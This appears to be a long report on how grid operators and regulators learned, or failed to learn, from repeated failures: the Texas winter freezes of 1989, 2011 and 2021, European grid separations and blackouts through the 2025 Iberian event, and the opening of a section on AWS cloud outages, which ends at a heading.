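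Some gas companies had volunteered to let ERCOT cut their power in an emergency. Occidental was one of them, and ERCOT disconnected it on February 2, 2011. Such an arrangement is reasonable for a factory that can stop for an hour, but not for a company that supplies fuel to power plants.

### Voluntary advice after 1989

On December 23, 1989, temperatures fell to minus 1 degree Fahrenheit (minus 18 Celsius) in Dallas and 7 degrees in Houston. ERCOT had met record demand the day before, but another 4,700 MW of generation failed between midnight and 7 a.m. Utilities that were short of power began cutting off customers. At around 10:20 a.m., seven more generating units shut down almost simultaneously, and ERCOT ordered system-wide rolling blackouts for the first time. The cuts totaled 1,710 MW. Frozen instruments accounted for most of the lost capacity, but six units had problems because fish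 clogged their water intakes.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas, which regulates electricity in the state, investigated and reported in November 1990. The blog Texas Vox quotes its finding that the most common technical faults were missing or nonworking heat tracing and poor insulation on sensing lines. The commission recommended better winterization but did not require it. It said that "only direct experience with another deep freeze will ascertain" whether the repairs were sufficient.

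The next deep freeze came 21 years later, but milder cold exposed the gas problem in the meantime. In February 2003, a gas shortage shut down three generating units with a combined 745 MW, and ERCOT declared an emergency. Gas companies were cutting off uses that did not meet a human need, so ERCOT's chief operating officer signed affidavits saying that fuel for power plants did. FERC and NERC later found that plant owners had let the measures recommended after 1989 lapse between the two freezes.

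### The February 2011 freeze

Forecasters predicted the 2011 cold accurately, and plant owners reported having winterization procedures. ERCOT had nominal generating capacity 57 percent above its expected winter peak demand. It began the first day of the emergency with 3,100 MW in reserve, above the required 2,300 MW.

Over that day and the next, 193 generating units failed or lost part of their output. Their losses totaled 29,729 MW, though not all at the same time. The largest net loss at any moment was 14,702 MW, on the morning of February 2. Owners had taken another 11,566 MW out of service for scheduled work before the storm, so about a third of the fleet was unavailable at the worst point.

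ERCOT ordered 4,000 MW of load shedding, which affected 3.2 million customers and lasted more than seven hours. (When comparing the event with 1989, the investigators put the total at 4,900 MW.) The investigators thought ERCOT's quick decision had very likely prevented an uncontrolled blackout of the whole grid. Recovery from such a blackout would have depended on generators that can start without outside power, and nearly half of these were out of service.

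The investigators also found that, of the 56 or more units that failed in 1989, 43 were still in service in 2011, and 26 of those had problems again. Those 26 made up 60 percent of the surviving units but only 42 percent of their capacity. The other 17 did not have problems again, but milder weather may explain that as much as repairs do, since Dallas was 14 degrees Fahrenheit warmer in 2011 than in 1989.

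The performance of the whole fleet is stronger evidence that the commission's 1990 advice had little lasting effect. ERCOT lost capacity equal to 31 percent of peak demand in 1989 and 26 percent in 2011, when the cold was less extreme. The comparison is imprecise because the two fleets differed and the 2011 cold spell was the longest in 25 years. But frozen instruments, which the commission had warned about, caused the largest group of failures in both years.

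Eight days later, low temperatures returned and ERCOT set a new record for winter demand without load shedding. Many of the repairs made on February 2 were still in place. The cold was also less severe and less sustained, and the wind was weaker.

### What Texas did with the 2011 advice

Documents from 2011 and 2012 show that Texas acted on many of the recommendations made after the 2011 failure, most of them about how ERCOT ran the grid. The advice about equipment at power plants remained largely voluntary. After the much larger failure of 2021, journalists and politicians nonetheless often said that Texas had ignored the warnings of 2011. The Austin television station KVUE carried an investigation that accused state officials of failing to ensure winter readiness "despite three decades of warnings".

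A June 2011 state law required the Public Utility Commission to review power companies' emergency plans. The commission hired the consultancy Quanta Technology, which presented its findings in the *Report on Extreme Weather Preparedness Best Practices* (2012). The table compares some of its main recommendations with what followed.

| Advice from FERC and NERC in 2011 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Give ERCOT more say over scheduled shutdowns | ERCOT greatly lengthened the period in which owners needed its approval |
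| Let ERCOT hold more reserves in extreme cold | ERCOT reinforced its authority to do so |
| Check that plants can restart a dead grid | ERCOT gained the power to test them at random |
| Use 2011 as an extreme case in winter planning | ERCOT added studies of extreme conditions to its seasonal forecasts |
| Find out the lowest temperature at which each plant can run | ERCOT collected design temperatures and used them in its forecasts |
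| Make winterization plans mandatory and consider penalties | Texas reviewed plans but did not penalize owners who failed to carry them out |
| Design new plants for the lowest temperature on record nearby | This remained the owner's choice |
| Amend NERC's standards to require winterization | NERC issued voluntary guidance instead |

ERCOT and the regional reliability organization also held workshops on winterization and surveyed plant owners. Consultants at Quanta Technology believed that many owners had applied the lessons of 2011, but the written plans only partly supported this. Of the 119 detailed plans the consultants examined, about 47 percent had a cold-weather checklist. Many plans covered fires, chemical spills and bomb threats but not how to keep the plant running in a freeze. The 47 percent figure probably understates how much owners prepared, because some companies kept their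 winter procedures in other documents and wind farms had less use for a checklist.

The more serious weakness was legal. Texas required owners to write emergency plans, but the commission had no authority to act when an owner failed to carry out its plan properly. The consultants suggested that owners might need "more impetus" to make the good practices permanent. They also told the commission to weigh any new requirements against the market's existing incentives, because a plant that kept running through a freeze could sell its power at up to $3,000 per megawatt-hour, a limit that had since risen to $4,500.

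The advice was therefore not ignored entirely, but the part about making winterization compulsory nearly was. FERC and NERC had said in 2011 that, without a rule directly requiring plants to winterize, readiness depended on the choices of plant managers and companies. That remained true in Texas for another ten years. NERC returned to the idea of a binding standard after another cold spell in January 2018, but it was still drafting it when the next severe freeze arrived.

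### The February 2021 failure

The storm of February 2021, often called Winter Storm Uri, brought temperatures to Dallas as low as those of 1989, and the cold lasted longer. ERCOT began load shedding soon after 1 a.m. on February 15. Plants kept failing, and the frequency fell below 59.4 cycles per second for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, protective equipment could have disconnected many more generators, and the grid might have collapsed. At the peak, ERCOT had about 20,000 MW of demand disconnected, at least four times as much as in 2011.

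For the 54 hours from 7 a.m. on February 15, 2021, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable in ERCOT, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). This was nearly half of the highest winter demand ERCOT had recorded. FERC and NERC described the unplanned outages as more than four times as large as those of 2011, but they were comparing 65,622 MW across Texas and the south-central states with 14,702 MW in ERCOT alone. A fairer comparison for Texas includes plants that were already out of service. On that basis, the 2021 failure was larger than the 2011 one but differed more in duration, with an average of 34,000 MW unavailable for more than two days, compared with about 26,000 MW at the worst moment in 2011.

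More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. Grid companies had planned to rotate the cuts so that nobody would lose power for long. But they had to disconnect so much demand, and wanted to protect circuits serving hospitals and other essential users, that many had no other customers to rotate the cuts to. Load shedding in ERCOT lasted about 70 hours.

The FERC and NERC report put the death toll at 210 or more, with most deaths connected to the power outages. People died of hypothermia in their homes, of carbon monoxide poisoning while trying to keep warm, and of medical conditions that the cold made worse. The Texas health department's final count was 246. In May 2021, BuzzFeed News compared all deaths in the worst week with the number expected at that time of year and estimated that the storm had killed about 700 people, with a range of 426 to 978. The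 official count includes only deaths that somebody connected with the storm, so it can miss a person with heart disease who died in a cold house. The statistical estimate can include such deaths, but it depends on assumptions about how many people would have died in a normal week during a pandemic.

Many of the technical failures in 2021 had also occurred in earlier storms. Investigators attributed about 44 percent of the unplanned outages across the affected region to freezing, including frozen instruments and ice on turbine blades, and about 31 percent to fuel problems, mostly gas shortages. Load shedding again cut power to gas facilities that supplied power plants. In 2011, FERC and NERC found that grid companies generally did not list such facilities as essential users, and recommended a review. But the two agencies also found that gas shortages removed only 1,282 MW from the ERCOT grid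 in that year's storm, and they left most of the problem to further study. Gas shortages were a much larger part of the failure in 2021.

The 2021 freeze also tested the changes that ERCOT had made. Its operators again shed load in time to prevent a complete collapse, with only minutes to spare. The information on design temperatures was less useful than planners had hoped, because about four-fifths of the outages due to freezing occurred at temperatures above the plant owner's stated limit. Planners had also treated 2011 as the extreme case, which was a poor guide to a storm that was both colder and longer.

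The 2021 freeze also severely tested the market incentive to winterize plants. ERCOT's price limit had risen to $9,000 per megawatt-hour by then, and the price stayed there for days, but owners whose plants were frozen could not earn it. The prospect of such prices had evidently not persuaded enough owners to winterize, for reasons related to who bears the cost.

### Compulsory winterization

Texas passed Senate Bill 3 less than four months after the storm. The law directed the Public Utility Commission to require winterization at power plants and allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The commission's first rule, adopted in October 2021, gave owners until December 1 to repair whatever had failed the previous winter and to carry out the winter measures that the 2012 consultants' report had only recommended.

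ERCOT's inspectors visited about 300 generating units in the first winter under the rule and have continued inspections since. A second rule in 2022 based the required protection on a study of past wind chill in each part of the state. The rules addressed the stages of the learning loop where the response to 2011 had stopped, by requiring owners to install the protection and having inspectors from outside the company check it.

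The law also closed some gaps in the review of emergency plans. According to the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Weather Emergency Preparedness Report* (2022), the commission must analyze the plans of city-owned utilities, which had been outside its authority ten years earlier. The current text of the Texas Utilities Code's *Public Utility Commission Weather Emergency Preparedness Reports* section sets deadlines of March 1 for a summer report and September 1 for a winter one. It also requires companies in the ERCOT region to give ERCOT their complete plans, whereas many had previously sent the commission only summaries. The deadlines may help preparedness last, since they require officials to revisit the subject even after several mild winters.

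Gas producers have lighter obligations. The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates oil and gas, first proposed to let companies avoid being classed as critical by filing a form and paying $150. It narrowed that exemption after legislators objected. Its winterization rule, adopted in August 2022, covers gas facilities on a state map of the electricity supply chain but leaves out many small wells. The commission inspects facilities and can fine their owners, but operators have considerable freedom to choose their own measures. Gas has no national equivalent of NERC, so the reliability of gas wells depends mainly on state rules and private contracts.

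NERC's first federally binding requirement for power plants to have cold-weather plans took effect in April 2023. A more detailed standard, EOP-012, followed in October 2024, and a third version replaced it in October 2025. Owners must calculate an "extreme cold weather temperature" for each plant and check whether the plant can run at that temperature. If it cannot, or if it fails because of freezing, the owner needs a plan to correct the problem, with up to 24 months to repair existing protection and up to 48 months to install new equipment. Owners may declare a constraint if they can show that a measure is not feasible, but the third version tightened the conditions for doing so.

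The temperature in the EOP-012 standard is the level that only 0.2 percent of local hourly readings from December, January and February have fallen below since 2000. Those three months contain about 2,160 hours, so on average the temperature falls below this level for about four hours a year. Over 25 winters that would total about 108 hours, and a few severe storms could account for most of them. A plant could therefore meet the standard and still freeze in the worst hours of a storm like that of 2021. The standard is less strict than FERC and NERC's 2011 recommendation that engineers design new plants for the lowest temperature on record in the nearest city.

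The timetable also limits how much the standard could have improved performance in recent winters. Under the latest version, an owner who identified the need for new equipment in October 2025 might have until late 2029 to install it. Any improvement so far from the standard has probably come mainly through planning, training, inspection and simpler repairs.

### The winters since 2021

The first serious test came in December 2022, when temperatures fell quickly across much of the country during Winter Storm Elliott. ERCOT met peak demand of about 74,000 MW, then a winter record, without load shedding. Farther east, the Tennessee Valley Authority and several other utilities cut off customers, shedding about 5,400 MW in total. Around three-quarters of the storm's freeze-related outages again happened at temperatures above the plants' documented minimum operating temperatures.

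This contrast favors the Texas rules, because the state had already required winterization and inspected plants, while NERC's first binding requirement was still several months away. But the storm was shorter than Uri and less severe in Texas, and ERCOT had obtained a federal emergency order in case it needed more generation. The failures in the Southeast are clearer evidence of how slowly utilities learn from failures elsewhere. Utilities there had seen Texas lose power for days less than two years earlier, yet many of their own plants failed for similar reasons.

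ERCOT served still higher demand in January 2024, about 78,000 MW, and came through the cold of January 2025, again without load shedding. In January 2026, Winter Storm Fern brought snow and ice to much of the country, and Gianna followed soon after. In September 2026, FERC published joint findings with NERC that the national grid had performed strongly in both storms, with no significant disruption to electricity or gas. Generator outages were similar in size to those of January 2025, and the investigators saw improvement over earlier winter storms. Gas production declined only moderately.

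The investigators credited lessons from earlier storms, better preparation, NERC's cold-weather standards, the decision to start generators early, and emergency orders from the Secretary of Energy. FERC and NERC wrote many of the recommendations and oversee the standards, so they were partly judging their own work. NERC's president, Jim Robb, gave a less reassuring assessment than the headline finding, saying that several problems had "brought the system close to the edge" and that operators could not accept this as normal.

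His warning is compatible with real improvement, since plants may fail less often in the cold while growing demand uses up the spare capacity that the repairs provide. Avoiding blackouts is therefore a crude measure of hardening, because a grid can avoid them with almost no reserve or with plenty.

Emergency orders explain some of the recent success, but probably not most of it in Texas. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Secretary of Energy can order generators to run in an emergency even if they exceed pollution limits. This adds capacity only if the generators work. ERCOT obtained such an order just before the load shedding of February 2021, but frozen plants still could not run.

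Batteries are a stronger rival explanation. ERCOT had only a few hundred megawatts of large batteries when the 2021 storm began and more than 10,000 MW by 2025. They can respond almost immediately when a plant fails, and they are particularly useful on winter mornings, when demand peaks before solar power is available. But they can't run for long. If 10,000 MW of batteries can run for two hours, they hold 20,000 megawatt-hours when full. A 10,000 MW shortage lasting the 54 worst hours of 2021 would require 540,000 megawatt-hours, 27 times as much. Operators could recharge the batteries whenever there was spare power, but that would be rare during a long shortage. Batteries may therefore have done a lot to prevent brief shortages since 2021 without making Texas safe from another four-day freeze.

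Milder weather is the hardest explanation to rule out. Texas had cold nights in all of these winters, and some places had severe ice, but the state as a whole has not had another spell as cold and as long as the one in February 2021. Comparing plant failures at the same temperature would test winterization better than counting blackouts. FERC and NERC found that outages rose as temperatures fell on ERCOT's 50 coldest days between 2005 and 2011. If the same analysis of the winters since 2021 showed fewer failures at 15 degrees, after adjusting for wind and changes in the fleet, that would be good evidence that winterization works at that temperature, but not that it works at minus 2.

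The record since 2021 therefore supports moderate confidence in the repairs to power plants. Their legal basis is much firmer than after 1989 or 2011, the rules are still in force, and the plants have come through several storms that could well have exposed neglect. The gas supply warrants less confidence because the obligations are weaker and the worst losses in 2021 came after days of continuous cold. Neither the plants nor the gas supply has since faced a freeze comparable to Uri.

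## European grid disturbances from 2006 to 2025

Unlike Texas, which runs its grid almost alone, most of continental Europe shares one grid. In 2006 it served about 450 million people in 23 countries, and each national or regional company operated its own part. One operator's mistake could cut off customers several countries away within seconds. Many of the reforms since then have therefore focused on what operators know about one another's grids, and four large disturbances between 2021 and 2025 have tested those reforms.

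### A ship on the river Ems

In September 2006 a German shipyard asked the grid operator E.ON Netz to switch off a high-voltage line across the river Ems so that a new cruise ship could reach the North Sea. E.ON Netz had done this several times before. It planned to disconnect the line at 1 a.m. on November 5, calculated that its grid would still satisfy the N-1 rule, and told the neighboring operators, RWE in Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands. The operators also agreed to reduce the power that traders could send from Germany to the Netherlands during those hours.

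On November 3 the shipyard asked to move the disconnection three hours earlier, to 10 p.m. on November 4. *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, published by UCTE (the association of continental grid operators that ENTSO-E later replaced), states that E.ON Netz agreed after another calculation but told its neighbors only at 7 p.m. on November 4. By then the trading rules no longer allowed a reduction, so more power was flowing than the original plan had assumed.

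At 9:29 p.m. E.ON Netz's staff confirmed that no line was over its limit. They judged from experience that the grid would satisfy the N-1 rule without the Ems line. They did not run the calculation, although the company's rules required a check. RWE ran the calculation, but only for its own grid, which was secure. E.ON Netz disconnected the line's two circuits at 9:38 and 9:39.

More than 600 MW shifted to the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line, which E.ON Netz operated at one end and RWE at the other. Protective equipment would disconnect the line at 3,000 amperes at E.ON Netz's end but at 2,100 at RWE's. E.ON Netz's dispatchers did not know about the lower figure. RWE said it had supplied the figure in 2003, and it mentioned the settings again by telephone that evening.

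The flow kept rising, and at 10:08 RWE asked for urgent action. E.ON Netz's staff estimated, again without calculating it, that joining two busbars, the heavy conductors that connect lines inside a substation, would reduce the current by about 80 amperes. Joining them raised the current by 67 amperes, and the line disconnected two seconds later. Its load moved to other lines, which overloaded in turn, and within about 15 seconds the European grid had split into three islands.

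The western island, which stretched from Portugal to parts of Germany and Croatia, lost 8,940 MW of imports, about 5 percent of its generation. Its frequency fell from 50 cycles per second to about 49 in eight seconds. Automatic relays then cut off far more demand than the missing imports, because about 10,900 MW of generation had also shut down. Much of it came from wind turbines and small plants on local networks, which usually had to stay connected only down to 49.5. The cuts totaled about 17,000 MW and left more than 15 million households without power. The northeastern island had too much generation, and plants that reconnected without control added to the surplus. Operators rejoined the three islands after 38 minutes.

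Load shedding worked here, though it had mostly failed in the northeastern United States in 2003. UCTE credited the automatic defenses with preventing a Europe-wide blackout. It was judging its own members and did not audit their data, but the frequency recordings support its claim. They show that the frequency in the western part of the grid stopped falling and returned to normal within about 20 minutes.

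The failure started from an old weakness. Seven blackouts had affected 112 million people in five countries in the late summer and autumn of 2003, by Bialek's count in *Why has it happened again?*. UCTE's members then agreed to a contract, in force from 2005, that bound them to a common operating handbook. A binding N-1 rule therefore already existed on the evening E.ON Netz skipped the check.

### Ten years from advice to law

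UCTE published its final report on January 30, 2007, less than three months after the event. Andris Piebalgs, the EU's energy commissioner, blamed two serious errors by E.ON Netz but also saw structural weaknesses in the network, according to Agence Europe's *Responsibility for 4 November power cuts laid at door of E.ON* (2007). UCTE made five recommendations and promised in a press release (UCTE 2007) to report on their implementation at the end of the year.

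| What UCTE recommended | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Include failures in neighboring grids in N-1 checks, and run the checks regularly by computer | EU rules on grid operation made this binding in 2017 |
| Write a master plan for emergencies, and coordinate the reconnection of customers | An EU emergency code followed in 2017, but left some measures optional |
| Set common standards for cooperation, data exchange and joint training | Groups of operators opened joint centers from 2008, and a 2019 regulation gave regional coordination centers legal duties |
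| Build a platform that shows every operator the state of the whole grid | Operators introduced a shared awareness system |
| Give operators more data on generators and control over them, and hold small generators to the same standards as large ones | EU rules of 2016 set common standards, but only for new generators |

Most of this advice eventually became law, whereas the American proposals of 1967 went decades without being enacted. But the central rules came ten years after UCTE's recommendations, and the one on generators left a large gap because the EU made the stricter standards compulsory only for new plants. UCTE had wanted them to apply to existing plants too. A wind farm built in 2010 could therefore keep its old settings into the 2030s unless national rules required a change.

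### Two separations in 2021

The shared grid split again on January 8, 2021. Warm weather and the Orthodox Christmas holiday had reduced demand in the Balkans while western Europe was cold, so a lot of power was flowing northwest. Some of it passed through a switch called a busbar coupler at the Ernestinovo substation in Croatia. The coupler set off several alarms over two hours, but forecasts suggested the flow would not rise much further. It did rise, and the coupler disconnected at 2:04 p.m. Other equipment then overloaded, and within about 20 seconds lines had failed from the Romania-Ukraine border to the Adriatic.

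The computer checks had given no warning because the grid model that Croatia's operator shared with others represented the two busbars as a single point, according to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021). The model therefore contained no coupler, and the automatic N-1 calculations never tested what would happen if the coupler failed.

The northwestern island lost 5,800 MW of imports, but its frequency fell only to 49.74 Hz. French and Italian operators automatically cut about 1,700 MW of demand from industrial customers whose contracts allowed it, and very few other customers lost power. ENTSO-E's *Swift TSO coordination mitigated the incident* (2021) concluded that operators had handled the event better than the one in 2006, partly because of the lessons of 2006, the binding EU rules and the awareness system.

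This comparison overstates how much the fixes helped. The island that lost imports in 2021 was larger than the one in 2006 and lost about a third less, so the shock was milder. The frequency stayed well above the level at which relays start to cut off ordinary customers, so the event did not test that defense. Reconnecting the islands took 63 minutes, compared with 38 in 2006. The awareness system probably did help. In 2006 operators failed several times to rejoin the islands with only a partial view of the grid, while in 2021 all of them could see which areas were in trouble.

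Prevention had improved less. As in 2006, the grid could not withstand the loss of one component, and the operators' calculations had not shown this. Generators again disconnected, about 5,200 MW in all, although the frequency stayed between 49 and 51 Hz, a range that new plants must tolerate. Some were older plants under looser national rules, but others violated the rules that applied to them.

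On July 24, 2021, a wildfire in southern France knocked out the lines connecting Spain and Portugal to the rest of the grid. According to the *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022) from ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, the emergency services had no effective way to communicate with the grid operator. The peninsula ran separately for about an hour. Some customers lost power, but the automatic defenses worked as planned and prevented a blackout.

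The investigators of the July event also warned that small generators were not meeting binding EU requirements, and asked regulators, grid companies and owners to monitor compliance. Fifteen years after the Ems failure, Europe had created the obligation UCTE wanted, at least for new plants, but nobody was reliably checking that plants met it.

### Trees and missing data in the Balkans

On June 21, 2024, temperatures passed 40 degrees Celsius in parts of southeastern Europe, and air conditioning accounted for about a third of electricity consumption. At 12:09 p.m. a major line in Montenegro short-circuited because vegetation had grown too close to it. Twelve minutes later a line between Albania and Greece short-circuited for the same reason. Three more lines then exceeded their limits by 20 to 30 percent, and protective equipment disconnected them within about half a minute, before dispatchers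 could reduce the load.

The region then suffered a voltage collapse. With fewer lines in service, the remaining ones carried more load, which lowered the voltage. Many transformers adjust automatically to keep the voltage steady for local customers. When the voltage on the main grid falls, this adjustment makes them draw more current, which lowers the grid voltage further. Bosnia and Herzegovina lost all its demand, Albania 97 percent, Montenegro 72 percent and Croatia 26 percent. Operators restored supply by about 4 p.m.

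*Grid Incident in South-East Europe on 21 June 2024* (ENTSO-E, 2025) identified several familiar causes, the first of which was uncut vegetation. Italy's nationwide blackout of September 2003 had also begun when a line, the Lukmanier line in Switzerland, flashed over to a tree. *Report on the events of September 28th, 2003* (2004), by the Italian energy regulator ARERA, starts with the loss of that line. Operators in 2003 had 24 minutes before a second line failed, twice as long as in 2024. North America has had a binding standard on trees since 2007, whereas the European panel could only ask each operator to check its national policy.

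The second familiar cause was an undetected danger. After the first line failed, the grid violated the N-1 rule because it could not survive the loss of the line to Greece. Computers repeated the N-1 calculation every 15 minutes but missed the violation because operators' models did not cover enough of the neighboring grids, and some of their lists of possible failures left out the line to Greece. The regional coordination centers had earlier judged the grid secure, too. The calculation failed even though UCTE had recommended in 2007 that operators simulate failures in neighboring grids, EU law had required it since 2017, and ENTSO-E had reviewed after the 2021 split how much of the neighboring grids each operator should monitor.

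The third was fast overload protection. The panel noted that the same kind of setting had been a main contributor to the January 2021 split, so it had still not been corrected everywhere three years later.

The voltage collapse itself was less familiar to the operators. The EU emergency code suggested measures against such a collapse but did not require them, and the four operators had not adopted them because they had not yet seen a need. On the morning of the blackout they considered the voltage better than usual, since the region's voltage was more often too high. Because of the collapse, most of the panel's advice on voltage dealt with low voltage, in keeping with a general tendency to prepare for known failures. The panel published its advice on February 25, 2025, two months before high voltage blacked out Spain and Portugal.

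### How Spain and Portugal lost power

April 28, 2025, was a typical spring day in Spain, mild and mostly sunny, according to the investigators' findings, which Balkan Green Energy News summarizes in *ENTSO-E publishes final report on 2025 Spain, Portugal blackout*. The voltage on the main grid began to vary noticeably at about 10:30 a.m. Operators saw oscillations shortly after noon and again at about 12:19. In an oscillation, generators in different places speed up and slow down against one another, and power swings back and forth along the lines between them. Strong oscillations can split a grid into separate parts, so the Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure, which included reducing exports to France and connecting more lines, and the oscillations died away.

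The procedure also raised the voltage, because the lines now carried less power and so absorbed less reactive power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) explains why Spain's shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power and so lower the voltage, did not counteract the rise. Staff switched them by hand and had disconnected some when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of the reactor capacity was connected, and staff had no time to connect the rest.

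Generators can also absorb reactive power, and many conventional plants were required to, but their response was ineffective. Most Spanish wind and solar farms ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed proportional to their output regardless of voltage. For example, if a solar farm absorbs 20 megavars (the unit of reactive power) for every 100 MW it produces, cutting its output from 500 MW to 300 MW reduces its absorption from 100 megavars to 60. The extra 40 megavars left on the grid raise the voltage, even if it was already high.

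Soon after 12:32 the voltage began to climb quickly, and small solar installations on local networks shut down. At 12:32:57 a transformer disconnected, cutting off 355 MW of generation near Granada. At 12:33:16 another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz, followed a second later by 928 MW across five provinces. Because these plants had been absorbing reactive power, each loss raised the voltage further, which made protective equipment disconnect more plants.

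The loss of generation made the frequency fall. At 12:33:19 the peninsula was no longer synchronized with the rest of Europe, and by 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the blackout was complete at 12:33:29 and the whole cascade took about 90 seconds. That figure must include the rapid rise in voltage, because only 32 seconds passed between the first large disconnection and the blackout. The blackout cut off all demand in mainland Spain (25,638 MW) and mainland Portugal (5,900 MW).

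### Why the usual defense failed

The panel that investigated the Iberian blackout had 49 members from grid operators, coordination centers and regulators, and experts from two unaffected operators led it. The panel published its final report on March 20, 2026, almost 11 months after the event. UCTE took less than three months to report on the 2006 disturbance, but its committee came only from grid companies, so the newer procedure is probably fairer.

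The panel called the event the first of its kind because, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), Continental Europe's grid had never before had a blackout that involved rising voltage and a cascade of generator disconnections. Earlier failures had involved overloaded lines, a shortage of generation or falling voltage.

Load shedding began automatically in Spain and Portugal in 2025 but could not stop the collapse. The relays respond to low frequency, and high voltage was already disconnecting generators by the time the frequency fell. Cutting off customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. Load shedding had helped save the peninsula from a shortage in July 2021. It was still in place in 2025 and switched on when it should have, but it was the wrong remedy for high voltage.

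North Macedonia had a blackout in May 2025, soon after the Iberian event. An ENTSO-E panel attributed that blackout to overvoltage too, Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026. Neighboring countries had struggled with high voltage for years. Investigators had warned about it, but European grids had no automatic defense against the cascade it could start.

### Competing accounts of the Iberian blackout

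The Spanish government and the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, published separate accounts in the same week of June 2025. Red Eléctrica blamed conventional power plants that absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and generators that disconnected before the voltage reached the permitted threshold. It denied scheduling too few conventional plants.

The government agreed that plants had failed to control the voltage and that some had disconnected improperly, but it also criticized Red Eléctrica's planning. One of the conventional plants scheduled for that day had become unavailable the evening before, and Red Eléctrica had not replaced it. The association representing large utilities such as Iberdrola and Endesa said that their plants had followed the rules and that Red Eléctrica was responsible for having enough of them running. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia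 blackout* (2026) reports that the government also rejected claims that the blackout showed the dangers of renewable energy or of closing nuclear plants.

The ENTSO-E panel had no mandate to assign liability, but its findings support parts of each account. Some conventional generators did fail to meet the requirement to match a reference value for reactive power at least 75 percent of the time. However, the rule set no response time, and owners faced no financial consequence for missing the target. An extra conventional plant would have helped only to the extent that it absorbed more reactive power as the voltage rose.

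Protective settings at many generators also differed from the requirements or from what the grid needed. Digital Substation reports at least ten disconnections that broke the rules. The slow manual reactors, however, were on the operator's side of the system. Sanchez Molina, in *Shedding light on the Iberian blackout*, judged that the panel's account fundamentally matched the government's. That judgment seems right about the mixture of causes, but it does not settle how to divide the blame.

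The findings give less support to the claim that solar and wind power were themselves to blame. Solar output was close to that of previous days. Wind and solar farms did contribute by running at a fixed power factor, but they did so under Spanish rules that gave them no role in adjusting the voltage.

### Old rules and a quick reform

Spain had known about parts of this weakness for years. Its rules allowed the main grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while Portugal's limit was 420. Digital Substation traces the Spanish limit to a 1998 operating procedure. The limit left only a small margin below the voltage at which generators could disconnect to protect themselves. Spain's voltage control procedure, P.O. 7.4, dated from 2000, when the country had little wind power and almost no solar power.

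There had also been warnings about generators. In 2007 UCTE recommended that small plants meet the same requirements as large ones during changes in voltage and frequency. In February 2025 Red Eléctrica's parent company told investors that renewable plants without the right technical capabilities could disconnect during a disturbance, possibly with severe effects. Neither warning was a prediction of the cascade that occurred two months later, but the conditions that contributed to it were already known.

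Red Eléctrica's managers said after the blackout that they had proposed letting renewables control voltage years earlier, and the Spanish energy regulator, the CNMC, had already piloted a new scheme. But the rules still excluded renewables from voltage control on the day of the blackout, according to a statement by industry associations that Strategic Energy published. The CNMC approved a revised P.O. 7.4 on June 12, 2025, 45 days after the blackout. That speed suggests that much of the work was already done and that the blackout added more urgency than knowledge. This fits Birkland's view that disasters produce policy when somebody already has an idea ready.

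After the approval, the associations were still waiting for full implementation in October 2025, when they responded to the panel's first report. That same month, Red Eléctrica told the regulator that it was again seeing sudden changes in voltage and asked for urgent temporary measures. Since the blackout, it has kept more gas-fired plants running to steady the voltage, at customers' expense.

The panel's final report added 23 recommendations, 13 of them tied directly to the causes, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). They include better voltage control by generators, corrected protective settings and defenses that can react to fast changes in voltage. The panel also wanted authorities to regularly review whether the rules still meet the grid's technical needs, Enlit World reports. Such reviews might have caught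 an outdated voltage limit from 1998. Spain has not had another blackout of this kind, but that is weak evidence that the new rules work, because the extra gas plants have been protecting the grid while the permanent repair is incomplete.

### Restarting a dead grid

After a total blackout, operators carry out a black start. They first restart power stations that don't need outside electricity, often hydroelectric ones, and then connect customers and other plants in small steps so that generation and demand stay in balance. Some first attempts failed on April 28, but by 3:30 p.m. Spain had eight separate areas running this way, according to Power Peak Digest. Power from France and Morocco also helped. Portugal's main grid was fully back at 12:22 a.m. the next day, and Spain's at 4 a.m.

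The CNMC, Spain's competition regulator, later inspected nine hydroelectric stations and one distribution company. It called the recovery "swift and effective", according to SUR in English's *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*. But it also found that nobody had ever tested the whole procedure. The stations had passed tests showing they could start by themselves with no customers connected. The regulator described this as only the first step and said that no test had covered any of the later steps.

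Most of the problems on the day arose in the untested steps. Some stations in the plans were unavailable, so operators used others. Several that started became unstable when they began supplying customers. The first groups of customers were too small for the generators to run properly, so the machines vibrated and shut down. The distribution company temporarily lost remote control of some substations and had to send crews, and its contact with Red Eléctrica was intermittent. Several restoration plans dated from 2016 and 2017.

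These findings come from a small sample, and the CNMC did not extend them to the whole grid. They still show that weak preparation can go unnoticed when the result is good. The blackout was in effect the first complete test of the plans, and it came on a mild spring day when two neighboring grids were able to help. A winter blackout that also affected France would be much harder to recover from, which is why the regulator insists that Spain must be able to restart its grid alone. It has called for joint exercises involving power stations, networks and control rooms, including some with failed communications. The ENTSO-E panel recommended black-start tests at least every three years, but a test that ends once the generator is running would not cover most of what went wrong in 2025.

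## Repeated failures at cloud and software companies

Spain and Portugal waited almost 11 months for the final report on their blackout. Cloud companies often explain an outage within a week, and sometimes they have already changed the faulty software by then. They own the machines, employ the investigators, and rarely need a regulator's approval for a repair. If slowness were the main weakness in how organizations learn from incidents, these companies should be the best at preventing repeated failures.

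Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, has a long public record for testing whether outages lead to lasting hardening. AWS promises a public postmortem whenever an outage has a broad and significant impact, and it lists 18 postmortems for 2011 to 2025. Eleven concern its Northern Virginia region, a group of data centers that earlier entries call US East. Some AWS functions elsewhere also depend on this region.

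### Four outages in Northern Virginia

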